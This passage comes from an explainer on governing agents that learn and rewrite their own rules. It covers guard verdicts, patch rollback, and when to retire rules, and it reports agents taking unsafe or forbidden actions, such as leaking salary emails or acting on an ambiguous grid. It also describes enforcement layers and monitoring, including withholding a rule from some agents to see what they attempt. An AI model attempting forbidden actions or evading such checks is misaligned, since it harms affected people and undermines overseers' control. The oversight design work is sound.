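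One confirmed failure can add a short lesson to the memory. In one task, the agent had to deal with power cuts in the "northern sector" of a city. It wasn't sure which grid that meant but acted on one anyway, and this failure added a lesson about resolving such doubts before acting. A new procedure is added only if the same failure occurs in at least three separate tasks and no existing procedure can cover it. A single wrong verdict from the guard can't change the policy for interpreting the guard.

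With learning, 14.0% of a stream of 1,024 tasks ended unsafely, compared with 28.4% for the same system without learning and 24.1% for the best competing system that learns. The agent also completed 76.1% of the tasks, up from 43.8% without learning. On unfamiliar tasks, learning reduced unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero in 200 tasks with deliberate attacks, but raised them from 17% to 23% in 100 tasks about general safety. That six-task increase could be chance. Training the guard on the whole stream brought the figure back to 17%, the same as without learning.

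SafeCoEvo's limits on evidence are instructions to the model that writes the changes. An automatic check confirms only that a change has the right structure and doesn't replay earlier tasks. A well-formed lesson that reverses old correct decisions would pass, so SafeCoEvo would benefit from something like Kang and colleagues' anchors. It also gets a verdict after every task, which few offices could provide.

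### Undoing a bad patch

If a bad patch gets through anyway, engineers can restore the previous version. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested this on software modules for a simulated robot arm. Before a new version takes over, their system checks whether the rest of the software can still call the module, existing policies still constrain it, it behaves acceptably, and the old version can still be restored. The new version then runs in isolation, and then alongside the old one without controlling the arm. The system continues to monitor the new version after it takes control.

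The initial checks stopped 18 of 24 deliberately faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. Running the new version alongside the old one caught regressions that the isolated tests had missed, which made up 40% of all those detected. No unsafe version was in use in the last of six rounds, whereas immediate replacement had an unsafe activation rate of 60%. Task completion was 67.4%, compared with 72.9% under immediate replacement, though the difference may be due to chance.

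Rollback failed in about 20% of attempts, even in a simulation built to test it. Rolling back a patch to an enforcement rule also reopens the gap that the patch had closed. Removing just one old patch is no safer, because later patches may depend on it and nobody has tested the remaining combination. A company that withdraws a faulty salary rule should restrict salary emails until it has a better one.

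### Whether to retire a rule that never fires

Model upgrades are a natural time to look for rules that are no longer needed. *Cortex* (2026) describes a system that removes each item in turn and reruns a coding agent's tasks. With a stronger model, it found that two of four items had become unnecessary. The system never deletes an item that wasn't used during the tests, so one deliberately useless item survived because the agent hadn't opened it in any of 18 runs.

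Caution about removing old instructions is justified. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) gives the example of instructions for streaming video from a living-room camera, which include technical tips and a consent rule. A better model may no longer need the tips, so removing them may not affect its test score. But if every test involves someone who has already consented, removing the consent rule won't change the score either, because no test covers what the agent does when consent is missing.

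Learning systems can also fail to drop a rule that no longer applies. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), three models had to detect that a business rule had stopped applying. All of them triggered the old rule's conditions, observed that the expected effect didn't occur, and still kept the rule at full confidence. The paper's explanation is that a missing effect only leaves a field empty, which is easier to overlook than a surprising new value.

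For rare harms, ordinary use gives very little evidence that a rule is obsolete. Suppose a salary rule wrongly delays two emails a month, and the company again considers one leak as bad as 200 delays. The rule is worth keeping if it prevents more than one leak in 100 months, or one in 100,000 emails if the agent handles 1,000 relevant emails a month. To show with 95% confidence that the agent without the rule would leak less often than this, the company would need about 300,000 relevant emails without an attempted leak, which would take 25 years.

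Replays are faster. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so 300,000 would cost roughly $35,000. But repeating one scenario 300,000 times provides little information about other scenarios. It would usually be better to narrow the rule so that it stops delaying the two legitimate emails.

An idle rule is most worth keeping when it is executable, because it runs in a fraction of a millisecond and doesn't distract the agent. Advice in a prompt competes with other advice, so it should be checked more often to see whether it still helps. According to *Making Agents More Consistent*, the old rule-learning systems SOAR and ACT-R slowed down or otherwise performed worse as they accumulated rules, and the remedy in both cases was to forget some of them.

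An enforcement layer can collect better evidence than a prompt can, because it sees every action the agent proposes. For each rule, the company would record how often a relevant situation arose, how often the agent attempted the forbidden action, how many blocks an independent reviewer judged to be mistaken, and whether another rule would have blocked the same action. An agent that learns from refusals may stop trying only because the rule exists, so the company should not tell some agents about the rule. Their attempts show what would happen without it, while the layer still enforces it and prevents salary leaks. The company has to restart the count with each new model and continue it for at least a full year, since some situations arise only in tax season.

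With such records, a company could retire a rule when there have been no attempts to break it for long enough, given the harm at stake, or when another rule reliably covers the same cases. It needs no statistics when the reason for the rule has plainly gone, for example because the company has shut down the tool that the rule restricted. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning. Retired rules should also remain available. *SkillCycle* (2026) describes a system that deactivates a rule but archives its text, so engineers could reactivate it if the old failure returns.
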